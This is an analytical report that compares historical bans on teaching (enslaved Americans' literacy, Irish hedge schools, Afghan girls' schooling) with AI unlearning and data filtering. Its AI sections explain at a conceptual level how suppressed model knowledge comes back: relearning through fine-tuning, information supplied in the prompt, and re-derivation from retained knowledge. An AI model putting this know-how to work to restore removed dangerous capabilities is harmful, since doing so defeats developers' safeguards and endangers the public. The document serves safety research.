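# How well historical efforts to withhold knowledge from capable learners predict the robustness of AI unlearning

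## What is being compared and how the comparison can be tested

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for changing an already trained AI model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, certain knowledge. It began as a privacy tool. European Union law gives people the right to have companies delete their personal data, and engineers wanted a way to do this without retraining a whole model. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have since used unlearning to try to make models that can discuss most of biology and chemistry but cannot help anyone make a weapon. Some developers remove dangerous texts from the training material before the model learns from it, which is known as data filtering.

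People in power have tried for centuries to keep knowledge from others who were able to learn it. Several legislatures in the American South made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read. British law forbade Catholics to keep schools in Ireland, and the Taliban have shut Afghan girls out of secondary school. The British Parliament banned skilled artisans from taking their trades abroad, the United States classified the design of the atomic bomb, and intelligence agencies kept new methods of cryptography to themselves. Many of the excluded people learned what was withheld anyway. Can this history help us estimate how long a developer can keep knowledge from an AI model?

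The comparison is only about how withholding works. It does not equate enslaved people, or girls shut out of school, with software. Denying these people knowledge wronged them, and some risked severe punishment to learn. A developer who keeps weapon designs out of a training set does no comparable wrong and usually has a good reason.

The answer matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that a company can open a closed model later but cannot undo an open release. After release, the company cannot see how people use the model or cut off their access, so it depends on protections built into the model. Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners first and published the full model only after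 finishing its safety evaluations.

Experiments are the obvious way to test whether such protection lasts, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that experimenting on training data can be expensive and error-prone, and that feedback is slow. A forecast from historical evidence would therefore be useful if it were accurate.

### How a language model comes to know something

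A language model is a network of many simple processing units. Each connection between two units has a numerical strength called a weight, and training adjusts these weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers gather text from across the internet, clean it, and run billions or trillions of examples through the network. When the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better. This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

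Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a small, chosen set of data. It is cheap by comparison, and the same report mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples. The lower price helps anyone who wants to recover withheld knowledge, because they only have to pay to change a model that somebody else has already paid to train.

A model can also use information it never trained on if a user puts that information in the prompt. For example, it can answer questions about a pasted page of an unfamiliar manual without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) counts the contents of the prompt as part of a model's knowledge, along with what the weights hold and any documents the system can look up. This definition is broad but fair, because a developer who removes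 information from the weights has dealt with only one of these three sources.

### Filtering, unlearning and blocking the output

In filtering, the developer searches the training texts for a subject, discards the texts it finds and trains the model on the rest, so the discarded texts never influence the weights. Many researchers also treat a model made this way as the standard for judging unlearning. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, describes the goal as a model that at least behaves like one retrained without the unwanted information.

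Retraining a model without the unwanted material is difficult, partly because it takes so much computation and partly because someone has to find everything that should be removed. Liu gives the example of searching a trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) for every Harry Potter reference. One scheme reduces the computation by splitting the training data into N separate parts, training a model on each and combining their answers. Deleting an item then means retraining only one of the N models, which takes about 1/N of the computation of full retraining. Liu notes that this scheme suits large language models poorly, because much of their ability comes from very large single training runs.

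Most unlearning of language models therefore uses a rougher method. The developer trains the finished model a little further to spoil its answers on the forget domain, the subject it should not know, while preserving its answers on the retain domain, everything it should still know. This is quick, but there is no proof that the knowledge is gone.

Blocking the output leaves the knowledge in the model. A developer can use a separate program to check each answer and stop the bad ones, train the model to refuse, or instruct it to answer as if it lacked the knowledge. Liu observes that this last method works best for famous subjects, because the model must have learned a lot about a subject, such as Harry Potter, to imitate ignorance of it.

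Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, argue that "unlearning" now covers two aims, removing information from a model and preventing certain outputs, and that achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. Their best example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training set held no unlicensed Disney artwork, but it did include people's own photographs from places such as Disney World, so the model can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse. The more familiar failure is the reverse, in which a model declines to answer but may still hold the information, and an unusual prompt may bring it out. Preventing an output can even require the unwanted information, since a program that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman.

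Developers of open-weight models have fewer safeguards to choose from, because output filters are separate software and not part of the weights. Whoever runs the downloaded model has to add the filters, and a person with bad intentions will not.

Other writers make much the same distinction in different terms. Floridi (2023), in *Machine Unlearning*, separates deleting information, which makes it unavailable, from blocking it, which makes it inaccessible. *SoK* (2025), an overview of the field, sorts methods by whether their designers intend removal or suppression, and adds that true removal often means modifying all of a model's parameters, which is hard at scale and may damage the model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) instead uses a scale that runs from suppressed behaviour, through weakened internal traces, to real deletion.

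The sources disagree on how to classify the methods. Bogen and colleagues class most unlearning for generative AI as output suppression, and *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* puts most methods that rely on further training on its lowest rung. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) classes two such methods, RMU and NPO, as erasure because it finds that no prompt, password or trigger restores the ability without a change to the weights. It also reports that light fine-tuning can restore some of what they erased. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which test to apply, which seems a good reason to care less about a method's label and more about how hard it is to undo. Where the distinction does not matter, this report uses "capability suppression" for any method that stops a model from showing an ability, whether or not the underlying knowledge is gone.

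### How withheld knowledge comes back

Withheld knowledge can return by three routes. To tell them apart, suppose a guild of potters wants to keep the recipe for a blue glaze from its apprentices.

In recovery from traces, the guild has hidden the knowledge without removing it. It tears the recipe out of the manual, but the pen has dented the page beneath, so an apprentice can read the recipe by rubbing that page with charcoal.

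In supply from outside, someone else provides the missing knowledge. For example, a recipe torn from a notebook may leave no impression on the page beneath, but a cousin in the next town sends the recipe in a letter.

In re-derivation, the learner works out the withheld knowledge from other things they know. For example, an apprentice potter who is never given the recipe for a blue glaze may still know which ores colour glass and how hot the kiln runs, and work out the recipe by trial and error after forty failed pots.

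Recovering knowledge from traces in a language model might take a cleverly worded prompt or fine-tuning on unrelated material. Supplying it from outside is more direct. A user can paste the missing text into the prompt, connect the model to a search engine, or fine-tune it on the documents the developer left out. Tse and colleagues rate filtering as one of the most durable defences available because nobody can reactivate an ability the model never learned, but they add that filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone provides later.

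Re-derivation is the hardest to guard against, because the knowledge it starts from is usually knowledge a developer wants to keep. Bogen and colleagues give the example of high-school chemistry, which can be used to derive the formulas of toxic molecules. Few people would accept a model that knew no high-school chemistry.

Shumailov and colleagues illustrate the argument with animals, starting from six basic facts, or axioms: ear, eye, tail, big, striped, gallops. Concepts built from these are theorems. Anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and anything big and striped that gallops is a zebra. If a developer perfectly deletes "tiger", all its parts remain in the model, because "zebra" depends on big and striped and "cat" depends on the rest. A user who describes a big striped cat in the prompt can then get the model to reason about tigers again, and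 deleting the parts as well would destroy the model's concept of a zebra. The same is true of a model that was never trained on tigers, so better unlearning would not prevent this.

Strictly speaking, the model recovered its knowledge of the tiger by a mixture of routes, because the user supplied a short definition and the model inferred the rest from what it still knew. The routes can overlap like this, so it is useful to record how much information someone had to supply.

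Fine-tuning raises a similar difficulty. When a model recovers removed knowledge through fine-tuning, which researchers call relearning, the knowledge may have come from the new data or from traces left in the model that the data reactivated. One way to tell is to fine-tune a model that never learned the subject on the same data. If the unlearned model recovers the knowledge faster than the other model learns it, remaining traces probably explain the difference.

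How badly a ban has failed depends on what one measures. One measure is the share reached, which is the fraction of the excluded group that gets the knowledge. If a guild bans its sixty apprentices from learning a blue glaze and three can make it ten years later, the share reached is 5 percent. Another measure is the difficulty of first recovery, which is the time, effort or money that the best-placed learner needs to get the knowledge. For the glaze, this might be one winter and forty pots. A ban can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The guild's ban has held for 95 percent of the apprentices, but that doesn't help if the guild wanted to prevent even one rival from selling blue pots.

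When the weights are available, the effort needed to recover the withheld knowledge for the first time is called tamper resistance. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports it as the amount of hostile fine-tuning that a filtered model withstood, up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens.

With open-weight models, the two measures are also closely linked, because the first recovery largely determines the share reached. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user, from ordinary people with off-the-shelf tools to organisations with resources like a developer's own. Ordinary people need no skill, because one capable team can remove the protections and publish the modified model for everyone else to download. In the guild, by contrast, each apprentice still has to learn to make the glaze. Because one team's work can spread so easily, Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open model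 by what a well-resourced outsider could get out of it through fine-tuning, not by how it behaves on release.

### What would count as a successful prediction

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether the history of withholding knowledge from people predicts how robust AI unlearning is. The nearest literature is about nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them into four areas: the early development of a technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Secrecy comes up in several of them, always as secrecy among scientists and states. Removing knowledge from a model is not one of the four areas.

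Other related works also fall short of the full comparison. *Restricting dangerous research*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reviews past limits on cryptographic, nuclear, chemical and biological research, but focuses on how governments might restrain AI researchers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists a review of historical information controls as future work, with a focus on AI companies' trade secrets. A Princeton CITP blog post, *AI “Born Secret”?*, comes closer by comparing an undergraduate's bomb design from the 1970s with what language models may soon be able to work out, but only as a passing analogy. Anyone who wants the full comparison has to assemble it from separate work by historians and machine-learning researchers, who were measuring different things for different reasons.

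Hatz defends the nuclear analogy on the ground that it can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It supplies concepts, it warns of what not to do, and it makes bold proposals easier to discuss. I think that is right as far as it goes, but

 none of those uses requires the analogy to get anything right in advance. A prediction does.

For the historical cases to count as predictive, a reader who knew only those cases should be able to rank filtering, unlearning and output blocking by durability in the order that the experiments find, and to identify the route by which each method fails. There are six possible rankings and, with three possible routes for each method, 27 ways to assign the failures, which makes 162 combinations. If all were equally likely, a random guess would have a 1 in 162 chance of being right.

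A model that never saw a subject has few traces of it to recover, so part of the answer follows from the definitions. Common sense also suggests that missing knowledge is harder to recover than hidden knowledge. Historical cases are useful only for what they add to this, such as how large the gaps between methods are, or whether learners tend to get knowledge from outside before they re-derive it when both are possible. A finding that all secrets get out eventually would add nothing, because no experiment could contradict it.

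Hindsight is harder to deal with because many of the AI results are already public, so nobody can now make these predictions blind. A match between the historical and AI records is therefore weaker evidence than a correct forecast written down beforehand would have been.

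## Laws against teaching enslaved people to read and write

From 1740 until the American Civil War of 1861–1865, parts of the American South had laws against teaching enslaved people to write. From 1829, some also outlawed teaching them to read. About four million people were enslaved at the start of the war, and the great majority could neither read nor write. Census takers recorded literacy among Black Southerners every ten years from 1870, so there are figures for how well the withholding worked and how literacy changed after it ended.

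### Writing first, then reading

The first law covered writing but not reading, which looks odd now because children usually learn the two together. *Reading for the Enslaved, Writing for the Free* (Monaghan, 2000) explains that colonial Americans treated them as separate subjects. Small children learned to read by spelling out printed words aloud, usually with a woman, and needed only a book. They learned to write later, from about age seven, with a trained male teacher, and needed a quill, a penknife, ink and blotting powder. People also learned the two skills for different reasons, reading for the Bible and writing for keeping accounts.

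South Carolina's legislators passed their law a year after the Stono Rebellion, an uprising in which 44 enslaved Africans and 21 white people died. They restricted drums, canoes and horses, and set a fine of £100 for anyone who taught an enslaved person to write or employed one as a scribe, but they did not restrict reading. They targeted writing because enslaved people who left the owner's property had to carry a signed pass with their name, home plantation and period of leave, and anyone who could write could forge one. Reading seemed harmless by comparison, since most slaveholders believed that the Bible taught obedience.

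Georgia copied the South Carolina code in 1755. In 1770 Georgia's legislators set a fine of £20 for teaching enslaved people to write or to "read writing", meaning handwriting. Print and handwriting looked so different that a person could learn to read one without the other, so the new wording allowed teaching enslaved people to read printed scripture but not their owner's handwritten letters.

Lawmakers began to target reading in the early nineteenth century, after slave revolts increased and the first abolitionist books appeared. In 1800 South Carolina banned enslaved people from gathering for "mental instruction" at night or behind closed doors. Virginia's code of 1819 went further by making any school for enslaved people an unlawful assembly, day or night, although an owner could still allow private lessons. As late as 1827, no state had a general ban on teaching enslaved people to read.

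In 1829 David Walker, a free Black clothes dealer in Boston, published his *Appeal*, which demanded an end to slavery and argued that slaveholders ruled by keeping Black people ignorant. Sixty copies reached Savannah, Georgia. According to Colette Coleman at History.com, Black sailors carried the pamphlet south sewn into their clothes. That December, Georgia's legislators passed one act that banned such writings and prohibited anyone from teaching any Black person, enslaved or free, to read or write. White offenders faced fines of up to $500 and possible jail.

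Monaghan's explanation is that the legislators expected the pamphlets to get in whatever they did. South Carolina had already tried to keep hostile texts out with an 1820 law. Georgia added a second barrier, meant to stop people from reading the texts that arrived.

Louisiana and North Carolina passed similar bans the following year, though only for enslaved people, and North Carolina still allowed arithmetic lessons. Virginia made it an offence for white people to teach enslaved people for pay. Alabama followed a year later. Then in August 1831 Nat Turner, a devout and literate enslaved man, led a revolt in Virginia that killed 55 white people, and many slaveholders no longer considered Bible reading safe. South Carolina passed a full ban in 1834 and offered informers half the fine. By then five states (Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana and the two Carolinas) banned all teaching of reading and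 writing to enslaved people.

A member of Virginia's lower house said in 1832 that he and his colleagues had "closed every avenue by which light might enter" the minds of enslaved people, and that their work would be complete if they could also destroy the capacity to see the light.

### How people learned anyway

The best-recorded early school opened in South Carolina three years after the colony banned teaching enslaved people to write. Alexander Garden, the leading Anglican clergyman in the South, wanted enslaved people to teach enslaved children. In 1742 he bought two boys, Harry and Andrew, aged fourteen and fifteen, on behalf of a missionary society in London that already owned slaves in Barbados. Neither boy knew a letter of the alphabet. After eight months of lessons, Garden reported that Harry could read the New Testament "exceeding well".

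The school opened in Charles Town, now Charleston, in September 1743 and had thirty pupils within weeks. By the summer of 1746, 28 children had finished and seventy people were attending, including fifteen adults who came at night. Garden wrote that the parents would gladly have paid for the teachers, even if it meant going short of food and clothes. Andrew proved a disappointment, and the society sold him in 1750. Harry carried on alone until 1768, when he went mad, the authorities confined him, and the school closed. It had been legal throughout because Harry taught only reading.

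With Benjamin Franklin's help, another Anglican charity set up four more reading schools between 1758 and 1762. Only one, in Williamsburg, Virginia, was in the South, and none of the four survived the American Revolution.

After Georgia's 1829 ban, teachers there had to work in secret, as others did in Ireland and Afghanistan. In *Black Reconstruction in America*, Du Bois describes a school for free Black children that Julien Froumontaine, a Black Frenchman from Santo Domingo, started in Savannah in about 1818. He taught openly until the ban, then secretly for many years.

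Most enslaved people who learned to read had no school. Some learned from religious owners, more often the mistress of the house than the master. Others learned from white children, free Black neighbours or literate enslaved people. Books were fairly easy to find. Country stores sold Noah Webster's spelling book, the standard text for beginners, and by the mid-1840s its publishers were printing about a million copies a year. William Jefferson White bought his copy at six for twelve and a half cents he had earned gathering chestnuts.

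Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland and became a famous abolitionist, described his education in his *Narrative* of 1845, and Monaghan retells the account in detail. When he was about eight, his owner sent him to live with the Auld family in Baltimore. After hearing Sophia Auld read the Bible aloud, he asked her to teach him to read, and she began. Her husband stopped the lessons, telling her in front of the boy that teaching a slave to read was unlawful and unsafe and would make him unfit to be a slave. Douglass took this as proof that reading was the way out of slavery.

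Frederick Douglass kept a copy of Webster's speller in his pocket and gave hungry white boys in the street bread in exchange for lessons from it. At twelve or thirteen he bought *The Columbian Orator*, a schoolbook with a dialogue in which a slave persuades his master to free him.

Douglass took longer to learn to write than to read, and by his own account it took years. He first copied the letters that shipyard carpenters marked on timber, such as "L.F." for larboard forward. When he knew only these few letters, he told other boys that he could write as well as they could, and they showed him more to prove him wrong. He then copied the italic type in Webster's speller, which resembled handwriting. On Mondays, when Sophia Auld went to a religious meeting and left him in charge of the house, he practised from her son's old copybooks. He later taught other enslaved people in a secret school.

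In the terms of the previous section, this was almost entirely supply from outside. Douglass was inventive, but mainly in finding new suppliers after he lost the first one. He probably could not have done without them, because the alphabet is an arbitrary code and even a clever person with a book has very little to go on without a helper. He got the knowledge in small pieces from people who mostly did not realise, or did not care, that they were teaching him.

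### How many people learned

Du Bois estimated that fewer than 150,000 of the four million people freed from slavery, under 4 percent, could read and write. He derived this figure from his estimate that well over 95 percent of Black Southerners were illiterate in 1863, not from a count of individuals.

Other estimates are higher. Monaghan estimates 5 to 10 percent, which she calls a guess at best. Collins and Margo (2003), in *Historical Perspectives on Racial Differences in Schooling in the United States*, prefer about 10 percent for the last years of slavery. Both estimates rely on the historian Janet Duitsman Cornelius, whose 1991 book *When I Can Read My Title Clear* is the main study of the subject.

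Historians base such estimates mainly on three kinds of evidence: autobiographies by formerly enslaved people, interviews that federal employees held with survivors in the 1930s, and newspaper notices for runaways. All three have problems. The autobiographers were far more likely than others to be literate. Lowcountry Digital History Initiative's *Samuel Williams and His World* adds that most of them explained how they had learned to read, or how they had been forbidden to, partly to show that the book was genuine. The interviews took place some seventy years after emancipation, so most of the people interviewed had been children under slavery.

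Monaghan cites a collection of runaway notices for 2,661 people who fled from owners in North Carolina between 1775 and 1840. The owners described 96 men and 3 women, or 3.7 percent, as able to write their own passes. This probably understates literacy, because an owner might not have known that someone could write, and the count leaves out people who could only read.

The estimates may therefore differ partly because they define literacy differently. An estimate that under 4 percent could read and write is compatible with an estimate that 5 to 10 percent could read at least a little.

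The 1870 census offers a rough check because it counted people as literate only if they could write. Collins and Margo's figures show that about 12 percent of Black people born in the South in the 1810s met that standard, but some of them had been free before the war. *Jim Crow and Black Economic Progress after Slavery* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2024) reports that about 6 percent of Black Southerners were free in 1860 and that about two thirds of free Black Americans were literate. So out of every hundred people in this age group, perhaps four were literate and had been free before the war. That leaves about eight literate people among the 94 who had been enslaved, or between 8 and 9 percent. Some of the eight must have learned after the war, so the literacy rate under slavery was probably lower.

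### What the laws themselves did

Some slave states had no law against teaching enslaved people to read and write, although Du Bois wrote that all of them had one. Monaghan found none in Florida, Kentucky, Maryland or Mississippi. She puts Missouri in the same group, although its legislature banned schools for Black pupils in 1847. Du Bois also wrote that people mostly obeyed the laws. Prosecutions of white teachers were rare. The best-known defendant, Margaret Douglass, had employed her daughter to teach free Black children in Virginia. The jury fined her one dollar, and the judge added a month in jail.

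Owners could stop lessons even where no statute banned them, because enslaved people had so few legal protections. Most enslaved people believed that learning to read was illegal wherever they lived. Sophia Auld's lessons ended after her husband told her they were unlawful, although Maryland, where the Aulds lived, had no law against them.

Most of the laws punished teachers, and owners punished the learners. According to the publisher's summary of Cornelius's book, the legal restrictions were less extensive than people commonly think, but the punishments were brutal and pervasive. In *Born in Slavery*, a collection of the Federal Writers' Project's 1930s interviews, Lucindy Jurdon of Alabama recalled that the owners "would whack our forefingers off" if she and others tried to read or write. Joseph Holmes, also in Alabama, remembered a mistress who taught people to read and write. The only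 punishments he saw there were for people who then wrote too many passes.

Lack of time was another obstacle. The antislavery writer George Stroud observed in 1827 that the law gave enslaved people no hours of their own, so that anyone who learned to read had to be a prodigy. A man in Virginia had made a similar complaint in 1723, seventeen years before the first ban. He wrote to the Bishop of London to ask for freedom and for schools where children could learn to read the Bible. The letter took him five weeks of stolen time at night, and he left it unsigned because he thought his master might have him hanged.

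The effect of the laws is hard to separate from these other influences. Census takers before the Civil War asked only free people whether they could read and write, so the census cannot be used to compare enslaved people in states with and without a ban. Data on runaways are a poor substitute. About 10 percent of runaways from Kentucky, which had no ban, could write, compared with 3.7 percent of those in the North Carolina notices. But most of those notices predate North Carolina's 1830 ban, so the law cannot explain much of the gap. Kentucky also bordered free states, which may have made forged passes more useful there.

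Comparing generations is a little more informative. Most Black Southerners born in the 1810s were past the usual age for learning to read when the wave of bans began in 1829, while those born in the 1830s grew up under the bans. In Collins and Margo's figures for 1870, about 14 percent of the younger group were literate, compared with 12 percent of the older group. If the bans had greatly reduced learning, the younger group should have been less literate. This test is weak because it mixes states with and without bans, and because younger adults may have found it easier to learn in the first years of freedom. Still, it suggests that the laws of 1829–1834 made much less difference than slavery itself.

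Poverty and a shortage of schools cannot explain most of the illiteracy of enslaved people either. The South had almost no public schools before the war, even for white children, yet in 1870 about three quarters of white people born there could write. Free Black Americans were mostly poor, and some Southern states banned their schooling too, but about two thirds of them were literate. The comparison is imperfect, since many of them lived in Northern cities. Even so, less than a tenth of enslaved people were literate, and the most likely explanation for such a large gap is the power that owners had over enslaved people's time, movements and bodies. The laws supported that power and gave it a public justification.

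### Learning after emancipation

Schools opened as soon as Union troops arrived. In September 1861 Mary Peake, a free Black woman who had already been teaching enslaved people, started one in Hampton, Virginia. Port Royal in South Carolina had eight schools by May 1862, and within a year it had thirty, with 3,000 pupils. But Edward Stanly, Lincoln's governor in occupied North Carolina, stopped a school in New Bern in May 1862 because the state's law still forbade teaching slaves.

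The minority who had already learned to read and write could now teach others. Organisers in Savannah, whose first school buildings included a former slave market, examined candidates for teaching posts in January 1865 and found ten Black applicants qualified.

Collins and Margo compiled the census results for people aged ten and over. These censuses, too, counted as illiterate anyone who could not write.

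| Census year | Illiterate Black Americans (%) | Illiterate white Americans (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1870 | 80.8 | 12.5 |
| 1880 | 68.9 | 10.0 |
| 1890 | 55.7 | 7.6 |
| 1900 | 48.2 | 6.3 |
| 1910 | 33.6 | 5.3 |
| 1920 | 24.2 | 4.1 |
| 1930 | 14.6 | 2.4 |

Black literacy rose from 19 percent to 52 percent in thirty years. Collins and Margo estimated that if the slow improvement before the war had continued at the same pace, about 76 percent of Black Americans born in the 1870s would have been illiterate as young adults. The actual figure in 1900 was 37 percent.

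The improvement came mainly from children. Most adults who had been kept from learning to read and write when they were young never learned later. Among Black Southerners born in the 1840s, 84 percent were illiterate in 1870 and 78 percent still were in 1900. Some older people did try to learn. Booker T. Washington, the Black educator, remembered people of fifty and seventy-five in the night schools, hoping to read the Bible before they died.

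Freedom did not immediately bring schooling to everyone. In the year before the 1870 census, only 9 percent of Black children and teenagers attended school, compared with about half of white ones. But a survey of white women and children in North Carolina factories in the early twentieth century suggests that basic literacy required only about eighteen months in a classroom, or three short school years.

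*Reconstruction-Era Education and Long-Run Black-White Inequality* (Jones and Schmick, 2025) studied schools during Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War when the federal government oversaw the South. It combined records of roughly 11,000 teachers of freed people with census records that follow individuals from childhood to 1900. *The long-term impacts of Reconstruction-era education* (2025), a summary from the American Economic Association, reports that Black men with more access to schooling in those years were 10 percentage points more likely to be literate by 1900. This was despite a violent reaction in which white Southerners burned more than 600 Black schools.

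It is unclear whether teachers account for the gains in literacy. In their online appendix, Jones and Schmick compared places with many teachers and places with few, and found no larger gain in literacy where teachers were numerous. The estimated difference was minus 1.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.7, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible. The gains in occupation, however, were concentrated where there were more teachers. One possible reason, which the study does not test, is that basic reading spreads easily from one person to another once nobody punishes it, while better jobs require more schooling.

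Ending the ban was not enough to bring wider progress. *Freedom Road Dead End* (2025) compares areas by the presence of federal troops and offices of the Freedmen's Bureau, the agency that assisted formerly enslaved people. It finds that Black people made more social and economic progress where the federal government did more to enforce their rights.

Sacerdote (2002), in *Slavery and the Intergenerational Transmission of Human Capital*, concludes that formerly enslaved people and their descendants took roughly two generations to catch up with Black families who had been free before the Civil War. In 1880 the older generation of formerly enslaved people was about 47 percentage points less likely to be literate. By 1920 the gap among the grandchildren was 16 points, or about 3 when Sacerdote compared people living in the same region.

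That conclusion depends heavily on the adjustment for region, much of which relies on data from families who moved. Sacerdote acknowledges that families who left the South may have had advantages to begin with, which would make the recovery look faster than it was. The census figures are also self-reported, and several economic historians told him that the 22 percent literacy rate in 1880 for people born into slavery in the 1850s looked much too high.

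Literacy is also a basic skill, and the gap was bound to close as everyone approached 100 percent. Althoff and Reichardt followed Black families from 1850 to 1940, with further data up to 2023, and found that gaps in education, income and wealth closed much more slowly. Families enslaved until the Civil War still have less of all three than families freed earlier, mainly because most of them were freed in states that went on to adopt the harshest Jim Crow laws, which enforced segregation and exclusion until the 1960s.

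Althoff and Reichardt compared families freed on either side of state borders to isolate the effect of Jim Crow laws. By 1940, descendants of people freed in Louisiana had 1.2 fewer years of education than those of people freed a few miles away in Texas. A third of the Jim Crow laws they catalogued, 283 in all, dealt with education. Southern legislators no longer tried to stop Black children from learning to read, but they gave Black schools shorter terms and less money.

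Slavery kept at least nine in ten enslaved people from reading and writing for generations, so the withholding was very effective in terms of how many people it reached. But it failed from the start if judged by how hard it was for an individual to learn anyway, since Harry needed eight months with a teacher and Douglass a few years without a regular one. Which measure mattered depended on what slaveholders feared. Widespread illiteracy helped them control a workforce of millions, but a single literate person could forge passes for a whole plantation.

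## Forbidden schools in Ireland and Afghanistan

Enslaved people in the American South rarely had a teacher who was free to teach them. Irish Catholics in the eighteenth century, however, had their own schoolmasters, and Afghan girls today live among many educated women, including dismissed teachers. If teachers and books are most of what a learner needs, bans on schooling should have failed in both countries. The Irish ban mostly failed, but the Afghan ban, now five years old, still keeps the great majority of teenage girls out of secondary education.

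### What Irish law forbade

Ireland's Protestant parliament passed its first penal laws against Catholics in 1695. William III had defeated the Catholic James II four years earlier, but he was still at war with France. Irish Protestants feared Catholic Europe, so one of the first two acts penalized Catholic schooling abroad. According to a University of North Carolina summary of the statutes, anyone who sent a child to a Catholic college, school or private household overseas, or sent money for the child's support, lost the right to sue, as did the child.

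The same act also barred Catholics in Ireland from teaching in schools or private houses, with a penalty of £20 and three months in prison, according to Library Ireland's *The Penal Code*, which is taken from an older history. Lyons writes in *‘Inciting the lawless and profligate adventure’* that the 1695 legislation also restricted Presbyterian schooling.

A Catholic child could still go to a Protestant school. The state later supported some, known as Charter Schools, which taught poor Catholic children English and the Protestant religion. Irish legislators objected to Catholic teachers rather than to Catholics who could read, so their aim was different from that of the American slave codes.

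Enforcement was patchy. In 1731 the Irish House of Lords asked for reports on Catholic activity, and local Protestant clergy and officials listed 549 Catholic schools, so they evidently knew of hundreds of illegal schools that nobody had closed. In the 1750s Archbishop Butler of Cashel expected the Catholic schoolmasters in his diocese to teach the catechism, and he summoned and reprimanded those who did not. He kept written records of this, which he would hardly have done if he had expected magistrates to prosecute every master he named.

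Parliament began to relax the ban in 1782, when it let Catholics teach if the local Protestant bishop licensed them. By 1793 it had removed the ban.

### How the hedge schools worked

Some Catholic teachers held their classes beside hedges, which gave the hedge schools their name. Others taught on riverbanks, under overhanging rocks, or in barns, chapels, mud huts and people's homes. A master lived on his pupils' fees and their parents' hospitality. He earned a little more by reading leases for the parents, measuring land, translating, and sometimes working in the fields.

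Almost every master taught reading, writing and arithmetic, many taught Latin and mathematics, and a few taught Greek. Masters in Irish-speaking districts taught in Irish, but by 1800 parents increasingly wanted English because it was the language of the market. Children learned to read from adventure stories, which government commissioners in 1825 blamed for corrupting them. Lyons thinks the commissioners attacked the schools mainly to clear the way for a system the state could control.

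The schools also trained their own future teachers. Young men known as "poor scholars" travelled long distances to study under an established master, and a promising student might later take over the school. Other masters came from families of Gaelic poets, whose old profession was dying. Parents could withdraw their children at any time, so a master who taught badly lost his income.

The quality of the teaching is hard to judge. Lyons admires it and describes a master's notebook from 1824 full of astronomy and calendar problems, but concedes that some of the rustic Latin that impressed travellers may have been play-acting. Ulster Historical Foundation's *Hedge Schools* is more cautious and considers any general statement about the masters' quality impossible. Some had studied for the priesthood, while others had learned only from other hedge schoolmasters.

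### The survey of 1824

Government commissioners surveyed Ireland's schools in 1824 and found 11,823 of them, with about 560,000 pupils. Ireland then had about seven million people, so roughly one person in twelve was at school. State-funded societies ran 1,727 of the schools, and most of the other 10,096 were hedge schools. Lyons estimates that there were 9,000 hedge schools with 400,000 pupils.

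The number of schools is fairly credible, because the appendix to the commissioners' report of 1826 lists them parish by parish. Ulster Historical Foundation's *1826-1827*, a guide to the appendix, notes that the entries give each master's name, the type of building and the source of the school's money. The number of pupils is less certain, and neither number measures what the pupils learned.

The 1824 survey is poor evidence of how schools fared under the ban, although people sometimes use it that way. By then Catholics had been able to teach legally for more than thirty years. The 1731 list is better evidence. It recorded 549 Catholic schools, while the 1824 survey found about 10,000 schools outside the state-funded societies, about eighteen times as many. Ireland's population only roughly trebled in that time. The clergy of 1731 must have missed some hidden schools, but probably not enough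 to explain the difference, so much of the growth presumably came after the authorities stopped enforcing the law or repealed it.

The survey does show that when the ban ended, Irish Catholics had enough teachers to build a very large school system in about a generation, with almost no public money. The hedge schools survived the penal laws, but in 1831 the government founded a system of free national schools, which had replaced them by the 1840s, according to the encyclopedia entry *Education*.

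### The Afghan bans

The Taliban, the Islamist movement that ruled Afghanistan from 1996 to 2001, retook power in August 2021. According to UNICEF's *2.6 million girls in Afghanistan denied secondary education since 2021* (2026), they have barred girls from formal education beyond grade six, the end of primary school, since September 2021, and women from universities since December 2022. In December 2024 they also barred women from medical training.

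In the same week of August 2026, UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, put the number of Afghan girls denied a secondary education at more than 2.6 million, and UNESCO, the UN's education agency, put it at 2.4 million. Joseph (2026), in *UNESCO*, reports that the UNESCO figure had risen by about 200,000 in a year and could reach nearly four million by 2030, which would require much faster growth. *Taliban school ban leaves nearly 3.8 million Afghan girls out of education* (Massoud, 2026) cites a larger UN count of girls outside education altogether, which presumably includes many who never finished primary school.

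Not all of these girls would be in class without the ban. The Associated Press's *2.4 million Afghan girls still barred from school, 5 years on* (2026) reports that nearly one million girls were enrolled in secondary schools by 2021. Poverty, war and conservative families already kept many others at home.

### Secret classrooms

*Beyond the Ban* (Reid, 2026), a report for the Afghanistan Analysts Network based on interviews with pupils and teachers, is the main account of what girls do instead. LEARN Afghan, which Pashtana Durrani founded in 2018, opened a school in Kandahar in October 2021 and expected to need it for two or three months. Within four years the organisation was working in 25 provinces. It supplies laptops, salaries, internet access and a curriculum, while the local community chooses the pupils and teachers and handles security.

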